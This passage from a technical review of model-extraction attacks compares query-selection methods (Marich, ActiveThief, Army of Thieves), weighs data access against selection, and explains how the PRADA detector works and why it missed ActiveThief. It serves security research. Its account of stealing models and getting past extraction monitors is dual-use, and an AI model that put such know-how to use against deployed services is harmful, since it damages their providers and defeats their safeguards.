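| Linear model, digits (90.8%) | Linear model | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 74.0% | 46.9% | 52.6% |
| Linear model, digits (90.8%) | Linear model | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Convolutional network, digits (94.8%) | Convolutional network | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 86.8% | 82.5% | 85.5% |
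| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (91.8%) | Convolutional network | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 56.1% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (91.8%) | Pretrained ResNet18 | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | 71.7% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| BERT, BBC news (98.6%) | BERT | AG News | 474 | 85.5% | 76.3% | 79.3% |

The digits are from MNIST and the letters from EMNIST, a similar collection of handwriting. ResNet is a family of deep image classifiers.

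Marich had the highest average accuracy in every row, but most of the query sets were close to the victim's task. AG News and BBC News both consist of news stories, so the BERT attack used data close to the problem domain. Handwritten letters share strokes with digits, and an O looks much like a zero. ImageNet also overlaps with CIFAR-10. Only the CIFAR-10 photographs were clearly unrelated to the victim's task, and the victim in that test was a linear model. Karmakar and Basu also list settings for attacking the convolutional digit network with these photographs, but they report no accuracy for that attack.

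On the linear victim, the photographs worked better than the letters even though they used about half as many queries, both for Marich and for random choice. This result fits the theory of halfspaces, in which inputs need not resemble the victim's data, but it gives little reason to expect the same from a deep network.

The two ResNet rows show how much Marich's gain depends on the substitute. Marich beat random choice by 15.5 points when the attacker trained a convolutional network, but by only 1.2 points with a ResNet18 that started from pretrained weights. The random runs with ResNet18 had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the 1.2-point gain could be due to chance. Switching to the pretrained network improved the random-choice result by almost 30 points, about twice as much as Marich improved the convolutional network's result.

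Marich's 27-point gain over random choice on letters is also hard to interpret. The entropy baseline resembles Marich without its last two filters, which discard only 36% of the candidates, yet it scored 24.6 points lower than Marich. Karmakar and Basu measured how long each filter takes but did not test how much each one adds to accuracy. They searched for good values of Marich's settings in each experiment but don't describe a similar search for the baselines. They also don't say which score guided the search, and a real attacker could not use accuracy on the victim's test set to guide it.

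The Marich paper does not test ActiveThief as a complete attack, on the grounds that it needs the victim's full probabilities, but Pal and colleagues used only top labels in their main experiments. The baselines include K-center and entropy, but not DFAL or its combination with K-center. Pal and colleagues also reached 63.75% agreement with a CIFAR-10 victim using 10,000 random ImageNet photographs, while random choice reached only 40.7% in Marich's comparison. The victims and measures differ, but the gap raises the possibility that the convolutional copies in Marich's comparison were poorly trained.

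### Discrepancies in the published figures

Some numbers in the paper conflict. The main text gives 86.83% for the linear victim attacked with photographs, while the tables give 81.06%. The higher number matches the result for the convolutional network, so it is probably a copying error. For that network, the main table lists 6,317 queries and the appendix lists 1,863, but the plotted results continue to about 6,000. For the BERT attack, the paper reports 474 queries and 85.45% accuracy in one place and 1,070 queries and 87.01% in another.

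The main table also understates the strongest baseline. Its "best of competitors" score for the convolutional digit network is 82.51%, essentially the result for random choice, but least confidence reached 85.53%. Marich therefore beat the best baseline by 1.3 points rather than the 4.3 implied by the table.

The listed settings do not explain the query counts either. In the attack with 959 photographs, the attacker starts with 100 queries and considers 50 candidates in each of ten rounds. This gives fewer than 700 queries, even if the last two filters remove no candidates.

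### Closeness to the victim

Karmakar and Basu's main goal was distributional equivalence. They report that the predictions of Marich's copies were two to four times closer to the victim's than those of the baselines, measured by the divergence. Marich's advantage in agreement was less consistent, ranging from almost nothing to about 30% over the other methods, and in some settings the best baseline did as well as Marich.

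They also tested whether the copies revealed the victim's training data through membership inference, an attack that guesses whether a given record was in the training set. Always guessing "member" would have scored 90%, because 90% of the test records were members. With the ResNet18 copy, the attack scored 90.4% and recognised only 10.5% of the non-members.

The non-members came from a different dataset as well. For the linear digit classifier, they were handwritten letters or CIFAR-10 photographs, so the attack could succeed by separating digits from other images. A more relevant privacy test would use digits left out of the victim's training data, since an attacker trying to expose a training record has to distinguish it from similar records.

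## Army of Thieves and selection with several models

ActiveThief and Marich each use a single substitute network to choose which inputs to query. If that network is too simple for the task, or has learned little from the target's first answers, it will also rank the pool badly.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) ran ActiveThief-style selection against three CIFAR-10 classifiers and saw signs of poor early choices. Their pool held 45,000 artificial pictures of the victims' own ten classes, so the queries were on-topic. With 1,000 or 5,000 queries, active learning did worse than random choice in three of six comparisons. With 10,000 or 20,000, it did better in all six, by 1.2 to 5.2 points of agreement. The researchers suspect that a substitute trained on a small seed set learns too little to rank the rest of the pool.

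The best network size also changed with the query budget. When Oliynyk and colleagues queried with CIFAR-10's training images, an 18-layer substitute copied all three victims better than a 34-layer one at 1,000 queries, but worse at 45,000. Chance also plays a part. Baltz and colleagues found with tabular data, medical images and text that substitutes with similar agreement can differ on individual inputs, so such substitutes may also rank a pool differently.

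### Combining two strategies

In the thesis on the ActiveThief experiments, Shukla concluded that no one strategy suits every dataset and budget, and looked for one that would do well on average. The result was ActiveThief's combined strategy, in which DFAL makes a shortlist and K-center chooses from it.

Across four victim models and five query budgets, the combination had the highest agreement in 13 of 20 comparisons, K-center in five and DFAL in two. The combination beat K-center by only 0.5 points on average, and almost all of that came from a 2.1-point lead on the clothing classifier.

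A later test supports Shukla's diagnosis better than the remedy. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked each of four victim models with 30,000 ImageNet photographs and received only labels. The table shows agreement.

| Victim | Knockoff Nets | Uncertainty | K-center | DFAL | DFAL and K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.32% | 75.26% | 75.71% | 76.72% | 74.97% |
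| House numbers | 85.00% | 90.47% | 81.45% | 84.79% | 81.40% |
| Caltech objects | 57.64% | 56.28% | 61.19% | 46.92% | 55.70% |
| Bird species | 30.01% | 32.05% | 37.68% | 20.31% | 26.60% |

DFAL did best on CIFAR-10, uncertainty on house numbers, and K-center on the two tasks with hundreds of classes. Combining DFAL with K-center did not beat K-center alone on any victim and was 11 points behind it on birds. DFAL alone did very badly on birds, so its shortlist probably left out many pictures that K-center would have picked.

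Shukla calls the combination an ensemble, but both of its stages use the same substitute. If that substitute is poor, both stages suffer.

### Five substitutes

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single substitute with five: AlexNet, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B2. These public image networks differ in design, and all five started with weights trained on ImageNet. Their accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 56.5% for AlexNet to 80.6% for EfficientNet.

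The attacker trains all five on the same victim-labelled pictures, then scores the remaining pool in one of two ways. Consensus entropy averages the five lists of probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. If $q^{(i)}(x)$ is the list from model $i$,

$$S_{\text{consensus}}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} q^{(i)}(x)\right)$$

Label disagreement uses only each model's top label. If $v_k(x)$ is the share of models that choose class $k$,

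$$S_{\text{disagreement}}(x) = -\sum_k v_k(x) \ln v_k(x)$$

In both cases the attacker queries the pictures with the highest scores.

Suppose three models label pictures as no entry, stop or speed limit. Each model is confident about its label for picture D, but the models disagree. All three are unsure about picture E.

| | Picture D | Picture E |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
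| Model 2 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Model 3 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Entropy of each model alone | 0.20 | 1.09 |
| Consensus entropy | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Label disagreement | 1.10 | 0 |

An attacker using any one of these models alone would rank D low, although at least two of the three must be wrong about the victim's label. Both ensemble scores rank D first. Consensus entropy ranks E almost as high, but label disagreement ranks it last because all three models predict "no entry".

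Label disagreement is also a coarse measure. Five votes can split in only seven ways, from unanimous to all different, so many pictures in a pool of over a million will tie. Jindal and colleagues do not say how they break ties.

When the five substitutes disagree, they may have yet to learn something, the answer may be arbitrary, as in the BERT experiments, or AlexNet may simply be wrong. Jindal and colleagues noticed that some substitutes became less accurate as the attack went on, and suggest that an image useful to one network may not be useful to another.

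The finished copy answers by majority vote, giving the label that at least three of the five models choose.

### Results with 30,000 queries

The victims were ResNet-34 classifiers of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), Caltech objects and bird species. The attacker had 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and received only labels from the victims. It used 3,000 of its 30,000 queries for validation and sent the rest in ten batches of 2,700, choosing the first batch at random. The table shows agreement, with the ensemble's results in the last three columns.

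| Victim | Random | Uncertainty | K-center | Consensus entropy | Label disagreement | Ensemble with K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88% | 75.26% | 75.71% | 82.97% | 83.82% | 82.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78% | 40.80% | 42.77% | 49.90% | 47.95% | 50.44% |
| Caltech objects | 61.17% | 56.28% | 61.19% | 64.92% | 66.10% | 69.65% |
| Bird species | 36.90% | 32.05% | 37.68% | 41.68% | 36.46% | 50.17% |

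With consensus entropy, the ensemble beat ActiveThief's K-center by 3.7 to 7.3 points at equal budgets, though the two methods did not always attack the same victims. Jindal and colleagues evidently copied the uncertainty and K-center figures for CIFAR-10, objects and birds from *Black-Box Dissector*, since the figures are identical. The victims in that earlier study had nearly the same accuracy as theirs but came from separate training runs.

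Jindal and colleagues also tried using the pictures left in the pool once the query budget was spent. They flipped each one horizontally and kept it if all five models gave it the same label with at least 90% confidence and no more than one model changed its label after the flip. The ensemble then trained on these pictures with its own labels, which required no further queries. Agreement rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points in five of eight comparisons and fell by 1.9 to 2.9 points in the other three. Jindal and colleagues attribute the losses to class imbalance, because the pictures that pass the test tend to belong to classes the ensemble already classifies well.

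### Better queries or a better copy

The ensemble may have done better because it chose better queries or because five models voted on each answer. The scores of its individual members help separate these explanations. One member, ResNet-34, has the same architecture as the single-model copies and learned from the queries the ensemble chose, but its own score involves no voting.

| Victim | ResNet-34, random queries | ResNet-34, ensemble's queries | Five-model vote | Best single member |
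|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.88% | 75.33% | 83.82% | 87.12% (EfficientNet) |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.78% | 44.36% | 49.90% | 48.68% (EfficientNet) |
| Caltech objects | 61.17% | 61.93% | 66.10% | 63.92% (EfficientNet) |
| Bird species | 36.90% | 39.16% | 41.68% | 39.52% (DenseNet) |

The vote column gives the better of the two selection scores, without K-center or the extra training. Compared with random choice, the ensemble's queries improved ResNet-34 by only 0.8 points on average and made it worse on CIFAR-10. Replacing that ResNet-34 with the five-model vote added another 5.2 points, so most of the improvement came from using five models as the copy rather than from the queries. Even the 0.8 points may be an overestimate, because Jindal and colleagues report each member's highest score.

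Much of the vote's advantage may come from including stronger networks. On CIFAR-10, EfficientNet alone agreed with the victim more often than the ensemble did. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) show how much the choice of network can matter without active selection. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,000 random ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-34 substitute reached 64.53% agreement, while one built on CLIP, a large public model trained on images and their captions, reached 77.12%.

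Selection made a large difference on the bird dataset. With the same five networks, agreement was 36.46% with label disagreement, 41.68% with consensus entropy and 50.17% after adding K-center. The label-disagreement ensemble did slightly worse than one ResNet-34 with random queries. With 200 species, five models may often predict five different species for an out-of-domain photograph. Many photographs would then tie for the top score, and the choice among them would be close to arbitrary. K-center spreads the queries over the classes, and it added almost nothing on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

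Jindal and colleagues do not report the most useful control, a vote among five models trained on random queries. Without it, their results don't show how much selecting queries with an ensemble adds to an ensemble copy.

The setup also favored the attack because all five networks had already trained on ImageNet, the pool of pictures they were ranking. An attacker who collected new photographs from the web would not have this advantage.

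### The 21% gain in transferability

Jindal and colleagues claim 21% higher transferability on CIFAR-10 than earlier work. The 21% is a difference in percentage points, since their ResNet-34 copy scored 97.64% and the copy in *Black-Box Dissector* scored 76.63%, a relative increase of 27%. They also claim an improvement of "at least 3%" over the basic versions of earlier attacks. On CIFAR-10 this holds only in relative terms, because accuracy rose by 2.6 points, from 80.47% to 83.06%.

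Only the ensemble member with the victim's architecture has the high transferability. An attacker who did not know that architecture would not know which member to use.

| Copy used to build the adversarial examples | Transferability |
|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 97.64% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.64% |
| AlexNet | 59.66% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 54.81% |
| MobileNetV3 | 52.41% |

EfficientNet's predictions matched the CIFAR-10 victim's most often, but the adversarial examples made with it were among the least effective at fooling the victim. Jindal and colleagues conclude that EfficientNet learned to classify the images well without reproducing the victim's decision boundaries.

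ResNet-34's score is harder to explain. The ResNet-34 copy and the K-center copy from the earlier study both agreed with the victim on about 75% of the test pictures, but the K-center copy's transferability was only 57.44%. Better queries are unlikely to explain a 40-point difference between copies with almost the same agreement. The two networks may have kept many of the same internal features if the victim also started from public ImageNet weights, but Jindal and colleagues do not say how they initialised it.

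*Army of Thieves* took the earlier transferability scores directly from *Black-Box Dissector*. Both studies limited each pixel's change to 8/255 of the brightness range and used projected gradient descent, which builds an adversarial example in many small steps. But the victim models differed, and other settings may have too.

### Reinforcement learning and later methods

In *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*, Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) controlled the queries with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards which actions to take. Knockoff Nets had used rewards to choose among categories of photographs. Here the agent decides how to alter a picture, so the attack is closer to query synthesis than to selection from a pool.

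For each query, the attacker draws a picture at random, or generates noise if it has no pictures. The agent sets target class probabilities and a limit on how much the picture can change. The attacker then alters the picture to push the substitute's output towards the target, sends it to the victim and trains the substitute on the 640 most recent answers. The agent's reward is higher when the substitute's loss has risen, which suggests that the new queries are unfamiliar, and when the victim's answers are spread more evenly over the classes.

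Zhang and colleagues tested this on a clothing classifier that returned probabilities, with 10,000 queries. The table shows the copy's accuracy.

| Method | No pictures | 20 unlabelled clothing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 54.7% | 75.2% |
| Random agent, same alterations | 44.2% | 72.7% |
| Random noise | 32.9% | 62.2% |

Training the agent added 10.5 points when the attacker had no pictures. When the attacker had 20 pictures, training added only 2.5 points, which is about as much as the results varied between runs. Having the 20 pictures added 20.5 points to the trained agent's score.

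Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for cases where the attacker has no public model similar to the victim to start from. They also showed how much Knockoff Nets depends on such a model. With 10,000 pictures from Caltech-256 itself as queries, a ResNet-34 copy reached 78.1% accuracy when it started from ImageNet weights and 20.1% when it did not. All five members of Army of Thieves started from ImageNet weights, and Jindal and colleagues did not test the ensemble without those weights.

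The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites Army of Thieves, Marich and AugSteal for query selection. AugSteal, a 2024 attack for label-only access, filters the pool using maps of the image regions that most influence a network's output, selects queries by active learning and mixes images to create extra training examples.

Oliynyk and colleagues list published attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers by budget, type of data and type of answer. Among the label-only attacks that use out-of-domain photographs and up to 30,000 queries, Army of Thieves has the highest reported agreement, at 84.12%. The ensemble reached this score after the extra training on its own labels, and it is three percentage points below what EfficientNet achieved alone.

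## Whether selection or access to data does the work

In the Army of Thieves experiments, choosing queries with five models instead of at random improved a single copy by less than a point. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that extraction attacks succeed mainly because the attacker has in-distribution data, meaning inputs from the same distribution as the victim's training data, and that the policy for choosing queries matters much less. They also think the threat is often exaggerated, because an attacker with enough of this data could pay people to label it and train a model without the victim.

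They count an attack as successful if the copy is nearly as accurate as the victim and needed no more queries than the victim had training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. This criterion fits an attacker who wants to steal an accurate model. They leave out attacks that aim to reproduce the victim's exact behaviour, so the argument applies less to attackers with that goal.

### One line or several

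Their simplest example is a classifier with two input features, $x$ and $y$, that labels each input by which side of the line $y = \alpha x$ it lies on. In the victim's real task, $x$ is always between 20 and 80, but the victim also labels inputs with $x$ between 0 and 20 or between 80 and 100. The attacker can query any input but does not know which range belongs to the task.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the attacker searches for the boundary at $x = 10$, outside the task. The label changes at $y = 10$, so the attacker correctly infers a slope of 1, and the copy will also be right at $x = 50$. Because the boundary is a single line across the whole input space, a query outside the task is as useful as one inside it.

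Now suppose the outer regions follow rules of their own, and the boundary between 0 and 20 is $y = 30 - 0.5x$. At $x = 10$ the label changes at $y = 25$. An attacker who still assumes a single line through the origin infers a slope of 2.5 and puts the boundary at $x = 50$ at a height of 125 instead of 50. Shafran and colleagues count the cost of two such changes:

| Victim | Lines | Parameters to estimate | Points needed |
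|---|---|---|---|
| One line everywhere | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One separate line in each outer region | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Two separate lines in each outer region | 5 | 9 | 10 |

Each new line adds two parameters, a slope and an intercept. The last column amounts to two points per line, although one is enough if the attacker knows the line passes through the origin. If these are points on the boundary, an attacker with label-only access would need several queries to find each one.

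The rule for the task itself is the same in all three rows. An attacker who knew that $x$ stays between 20 and 80 could ignore the outer regions and would have only one parameter to estimate in each row. The extra work comes from not knowing this range, which is why Shafran and colleagues treat knowledge of the data distribution as the attacker's main resource.

The halfspaces that Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied belong in the first row. A deep network's place is less clear, because its boundary bends from region to region but depends on features that many inputs share. Shafran and colleagues expect a large model's boundary in one place to reveal little about its boundary elsewhere, but how far that holds has to be determined by experiment.

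### Real inputs compared with extra queries

Shafran and colleagues first gave the attacker a random share of the victim's own training inputs, without the labels. The victims were a CIFAR-10 image classifier and a BERT model for the sentence-pair task MNLI. The table shows accuracy when the victim returned probabilities.

| Task | Victim | Copy from 10% of the data | Copy from 50% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
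| CIFAR-10 | 95.54% | 79.21% | 92.09% |
| MNLI | 83.64% | 77.85% | 81.94% |

For MNLI, 10% is about 39,000 sentence pairs. Krishna and colleagues used ten times as many queries, drawn from Wikipedia, to reach 77.8% accuracy on the same task. Their victim model was slightly more accurate, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one real input was about as useful as ten off-topic ones.

The victim's answers added little to these inputs. An attacker who received only labels did about as well as someone with the correct labels. Probabilities helped by about 4 points when the attacker had little data, but this advantage disappeared as the data grew. The copies also did not learn noticeably faster from the victim's answers. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim serves as a "labeling oracle", meaning that it provides little beyond labels.

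Part of this result comes from the design of the test. A network usually classifies its own training examples almost perfectly, so the victim's labels for these inputs are nearly identical to the correct ones. On other data, the two sets of labels can differ in ways that help the attacker, as when Correia-Silva and colleagues improved their rival models by training them on the victim's labels. The attacker in the Shafran experiments also had the unusual advantage of having samples from the victim's dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues classify such samples as "original data", a stronger assumption than having other pictures of the same kind.

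Shafran and colleagues then added queries from other sources until the total number of queries equalled the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, they used random images, photographs of house numbers and pictures from CIFAR-100. For MNLI, they used random letters, random sequences of real words and Wikipedia sentences. An attacker who already had half the training data gained at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on MNLI. With less data, the extra queries helped more, but usually not enough to produce a good copy.

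CIFAR-100 was an exception, which Shafran and colleagues attribute to its similarity to CIFAR-10. The other was data-free model extraction (DFME), an attack in which a second network learns to generate pictures on which the copy and the victim disagree. DFME used no real pictures but needed 20 million queries, 400 times the size of the training set.

The evidence about query policies is thinner than the evidence about data. Shafran and colleagues compared only the random and adaptive policies of Knockoff Nets, and tested none of the strategies in ActiveThief. For the policies they didn't test, they rely on research in ordinary active learning, where the best methods they cite improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 7 points with 5% of the labels and up to 5 points with 10%. They reason that if extraction is a form of active learning, choosing queries well should not save attackers far more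 queries than it saves labels in ordinary active learning. They are therefore suspicious of claims that, for example, an attacker can copy a BERT film-review classifier with about 2,000 queries. But an attacker who starts from the public BERT needs few labels with any selection strategy, so such a result doesn't require an exceptional one.

A gain of 5 points is not trivial either, given that five times as much data improved the copy by 13 points in their own CIFAR-10 test. The experiments related to ActiveThief still support their view that access to data matters more than selection. With 10,000 randomly chosen queries, the CIFAR-10 score was about 14 points higher with CIFAR-10's own pictures than with web photographs, while K-center selection added at most 3.4 points. However, those two tests used different networks and measures.

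### A victim with false answers for off-topic inputs

To test how much attackers rely on off-topic answers, Shafran and colleagues built a hybrid victim. It combines the original classifier with a second component that has decision boundaries of its own, like the outer regions in the linear example. The hybrid handles each query as follows:

1. The original classifier computes its probabilities after dividing every score by 2, which makes them less extreme. (The divisor is called the softmax temperature.)
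2. If the top probability is above a chosen threshold, the customer receives the original classifier's answer.
3. Otherwise, the second component uses a public pretrained network to compare the input with five anchor points for each class. These are the centers of clusters of training examples.
4. A random reshuffling has assigned each anchor point to a different class. The component finds the nearest anchor point, draws scores typical of its new class and returns them.

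Shafran and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the original classifier's scores on 5,000 training examples of each class to learn which scores are typical. If the classifier recognised traffic signs, a picture of a tomato might lie nearest to an anchor point for "no entry" that has been reassigned to "speed limit", and the customer would receive ordinary-looking probabilities for a speed limit sign. Similar pictures tend to share an anchor point, so the false boundaries are about as smooth as the real ones, and the customer cannot tell from a single answer which component produced it. But if the component that gives false answers drew new scores for every request, an attacker could detect those answers by sending the same picture twice.

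The extra queries were much less useful against the hybrid. Accuracy fell to around the level of an attacker who made no extra queries, and sometimes below it. The attackers with the least in-distribution data lost the most. Random words and Wikipedia sentences were affected less on MNLI, because they resemble the real inputs.

Ordinary services do not answer this way, so the experiment supports only the claim that an attacker needs in-distribution data if off-topic answers reveal nothing about the task. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of accuracy is also evidence that the unmodified victims did reveal something through those answers. They present the hybrid as a benchmark for attacks, not as a defence. If deployed, it would give some honest customers false answers, for instance when a photograph of a sign in fog fell below the threshold.

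They also argue that an attacker could not easily get around the hybrid, because ignoring its false answers would require recognising off-topic inputs. They cite a proof that such detection is about as hard as classification, but the proof concerns detectors that must stay reliable under every small perturbation of an input. An attacker with a folder of web photographs has an easier problem, since separating traffic signs from kitchens takes much less knowledge than telling 43 signs apart.

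Their estimate of how rarely random queries fall within the task's distribution is weak for a different reason. It depends mostly on how they scaled the victim's confidence. They give 0.00001% for CIFAR-10 and 0.01% for MNLI, counting a query as in-distribution if the victim's top probability exceeds 90% at a temperature of 2. At the normal temperature of 1, 59% and 45% of random queries met the same threshold. Suppose one of ten classes scores 5 points higher than each of the others. Its probability is 94% at a temperature of 1 but 58% at a temperature of 2, so the image counts as in-distribution only at a temperature of 1.

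### Copies made without in-distribution data

If extraction required in-distribution data, attacks without it should fail. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* describes a 2019 reproduction of Knockoff Nets on five victim models. The attacker sent 100,000 random ImageNet photographs and received probabilities. The second column shows how many of each victim's class labels also appear in ImageNet.

| Victim's task | Labels also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as a share of victim |
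|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| Bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Diabetic eye disease | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
| Traffic signs | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

The first three rows follow the same order as in the original Knockoff Nets results, with better copies where more labels overlap. The traffic-sign copy is an exception, because it did as well as the Caltech copy despite having no shared labels.

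Shared labels are only a rough measure of how closely a pool matches a task. The same paper counts no overlap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but later notes that they share families of classes. CIFAR-10 has a single class for dogs, while ImageNet has classes for many breeds. A photograph of a street may also contain a traffic sign even if its label doesn't mention one. The pools were therefore somewhat related to the tasks, but much less closely than the random samples of training data that Shafran and colleagues gave their attackers.

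Variety in the pool also mattered. When the researchers used retina photographs to query the other four victims, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. The mix of the victim's answers had a smaller effect within a single attack. The CIFAR-10 victim labelled few ImageNet photographs "horse", and the copy recognised 79% of horses, compared with the victim's 96%. The gap for automobiles was two points. The researchers suggest that an attacker might add queries for underrepresented classes, which is one thing a good selection strategy could do.

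The larger qualification concerns where the models started. All five victims and their copies began with weights trained on ImageNet. The team also attacked two smaller victims that they had trained from scratch, with different architectures from the copies:

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Copy as a share of victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
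| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% | 73% |

A difference in architecture probably explains only part of this drop, because a pretrained copy with a different architecture, VGG16, still reached 90.1% against the pretrained traffic-sign victim. Much of the success in the first table may therefore depend on features that both models had learned from ImageNet.

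Pretrained weights give the attacker indirect access to data, which makes it harder to separate the effect of selection from that of data access. Oliynyk and colleagues call these weights an overlooked part of the attacker's knowledge and note that researchers often don't report whether the substitute was pretrained. Pretraining is not essential. ActiveThief's substitutes were not pretrained and received only labels, yet the best one agreed with its traffic-sign victim on 87% of signs.

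The 2019 reproduction also compared answers with and without probabilities, using a set of copies that were mostly less accurate than those above:

| Victim's task | Classes | Copy from probabilities | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

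The researchers say that the loss is low or absent for the last three victims, although CIFAR-10 lost 17.5 points. The loss on birds was almost 37 points, far more than the 4 points that probabilities added when Shafran and colleagues queried with real task data. Their description of the victim as a labelling service therefore fits an attacker with in-distribution data better than one without. A human labeller can name the species in a photograph of a bird but not in one of a kitchen, so an attacker who queries with off-topic images can get the answers it needs only from the victim.

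### What the answers are worth

The economic part of the argument compares the price of queries with the price of human labels. Shafran and colleagues use CIFAR-10, whose 60,000 pictures would cost 2,400 dollars to label at Amazon's price of four cents each, or 2,000 dollars at Google's. They treat the pictures themselves as free because anyone can collect them from the web. If an attacker sends $n_a$ queries and also pays nothing for pictures, the attack is cheaper than labelling the dataset when the price per query is below

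$$\frac{2{,}400}{n_a}$$

The first and last rows of the table below are their examples. The other two apply the same formula to attacks with web photographs.

| Attack | Queries | Break-even price per query |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 20,000,000 | $0.00012 |
| Knockoff Nets, as reproduced in 2019 | 100,000 | $0.024 |
| ActiveThief, largest budget in the main tests | 30,000 | $0.08 |
| In-distribution pictures only | 3,000 | $0.80 |

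The calculation is good evidence against DFME, which stops being worthwhile if the provider charges even a small fee. It is weaker evidence against attacks that choose queries from a pool, since their break-even prices are 200 to 670 times higher.

The 80-cent figure is too high because the formula ignores the quality of the copy. Shafran and colleagues write that 3,000 pictures, or 5% of the dataset, are enough to extract a model, but in their experiment a copy trained on 10% of the training set was still 16 points less accurate than the victim. Someone who already has 3,000 pictures could also pay people $120 to label them, so querying the victim saves money only if a query costs less than four cents.

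Queries can be much cheaper than that. At the Amazon price of 0.0001 dollars per query that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, the 3,000 answers would cost 30 cents. Even DFME's queries would cost 2,000 dollars, slightly less than the labels. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service could cost an attacker as little as 30 dollars. These prices come from different services and years, but they indicate that a victim can be a very cheap source of labels even if it returns nothing else, which undercuts the suggestion that a human labelling service would often be the better deal.

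Shafran and colleagues note that the calculation would change for medical data, where equipment and long dealings with suppliers make collection the main expense. Attackers would save the most by doing without this kind of data. But in the 2019 reproduction, querying with web photographs produced a worse copy of the retina classifier than of any other victim model.

According to both studies, attackers can often collect data from the victim's domain, but the studies draw opposite conclusions from this. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* lists public datasets, search engines and data vendors as sources, and concludes that a realistic attacker can copy complex models effectively. Shafran and colleagues conclude that such an attacker has little reason to do so. Both conclusions can be right for different services, depending on what a query costs and how hard the inputs are to label. Shafran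 and colleagues later softened their position somewhat. In their 2023 abstract, they called the usefulness of these attacks "questionable". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they omit that sentence and ask researchers to redefine the attacker's goals.

### Later assessments

Surveys published since then weigh selection and data differently. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks with off-topic data as the harder case and attribute the success of Copycat CNN to "careful query selection". But the Copycat attackers queried the victim model with every photograph they had, so their results are evidence that a large pool helps. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* concludes from its colon-tissue experiment that extraction can recover meaningful behaviour despite a severe mismatch between queries and task, which is generous given that the copy had less than half the victim's accuracy.

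*SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, does not rank extraction methods across papers because the data, the substitute's architecture and the query strategy often change together. It recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues consider two attacks comparable only if the attackers know the same things about the victim's data, outputs and architecture. The largest such group among the 47 papers on image classifiers has at most 11 members.

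A direct test of the claim that data matters more than selection would try several selection strategies on each of several pools, from on-topic to unrelated, with the victim, the copy's starting weights and the query budget held fixed. The comparison of Knockoff Nets policies by Shafran and colleagues covers only a small share of these combinations.

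## Why PRADA's distance test missed ActiveThief

When Pal and colleagues tested ActiveThief against PRADA, which they describe as the best-known detector of extraction attacks, it raised no alarm. Extraction attacks take thousands of queries, so a provider has time to notice one and close the account before the attacker has a good copy. ActiveThief's queries would also seem easy to notice, because a traffic-sign service could receive 30,000 photographs of kitchens and dogs from one customer.

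*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) presents a stateful monitor, a detector that judges a client's accumulated queries instead of each query alone. The detector measures only how far apart the images are and ignores what they show.

### Distance to the nearest earlier query

The distance between two random points in a box follows a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between ordinary customers' queries to follow a similar one. The extraction attacks they considered usually start with a few real pictures and then generate thousands of altered copies. Because the attacker chooses the size of each alteration, many of the distances should cluster around a few values.

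For each new query $x_i$ that the victim labels $y_i$, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier query with the same label:

$$d_i = \min_{j<i,\ y_j=y_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2$$

For images, this is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. To save memory, PRADA compares the new query only with a subset of the earlier ones, which excludes pictures very close to one already in it. Once a client has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest:

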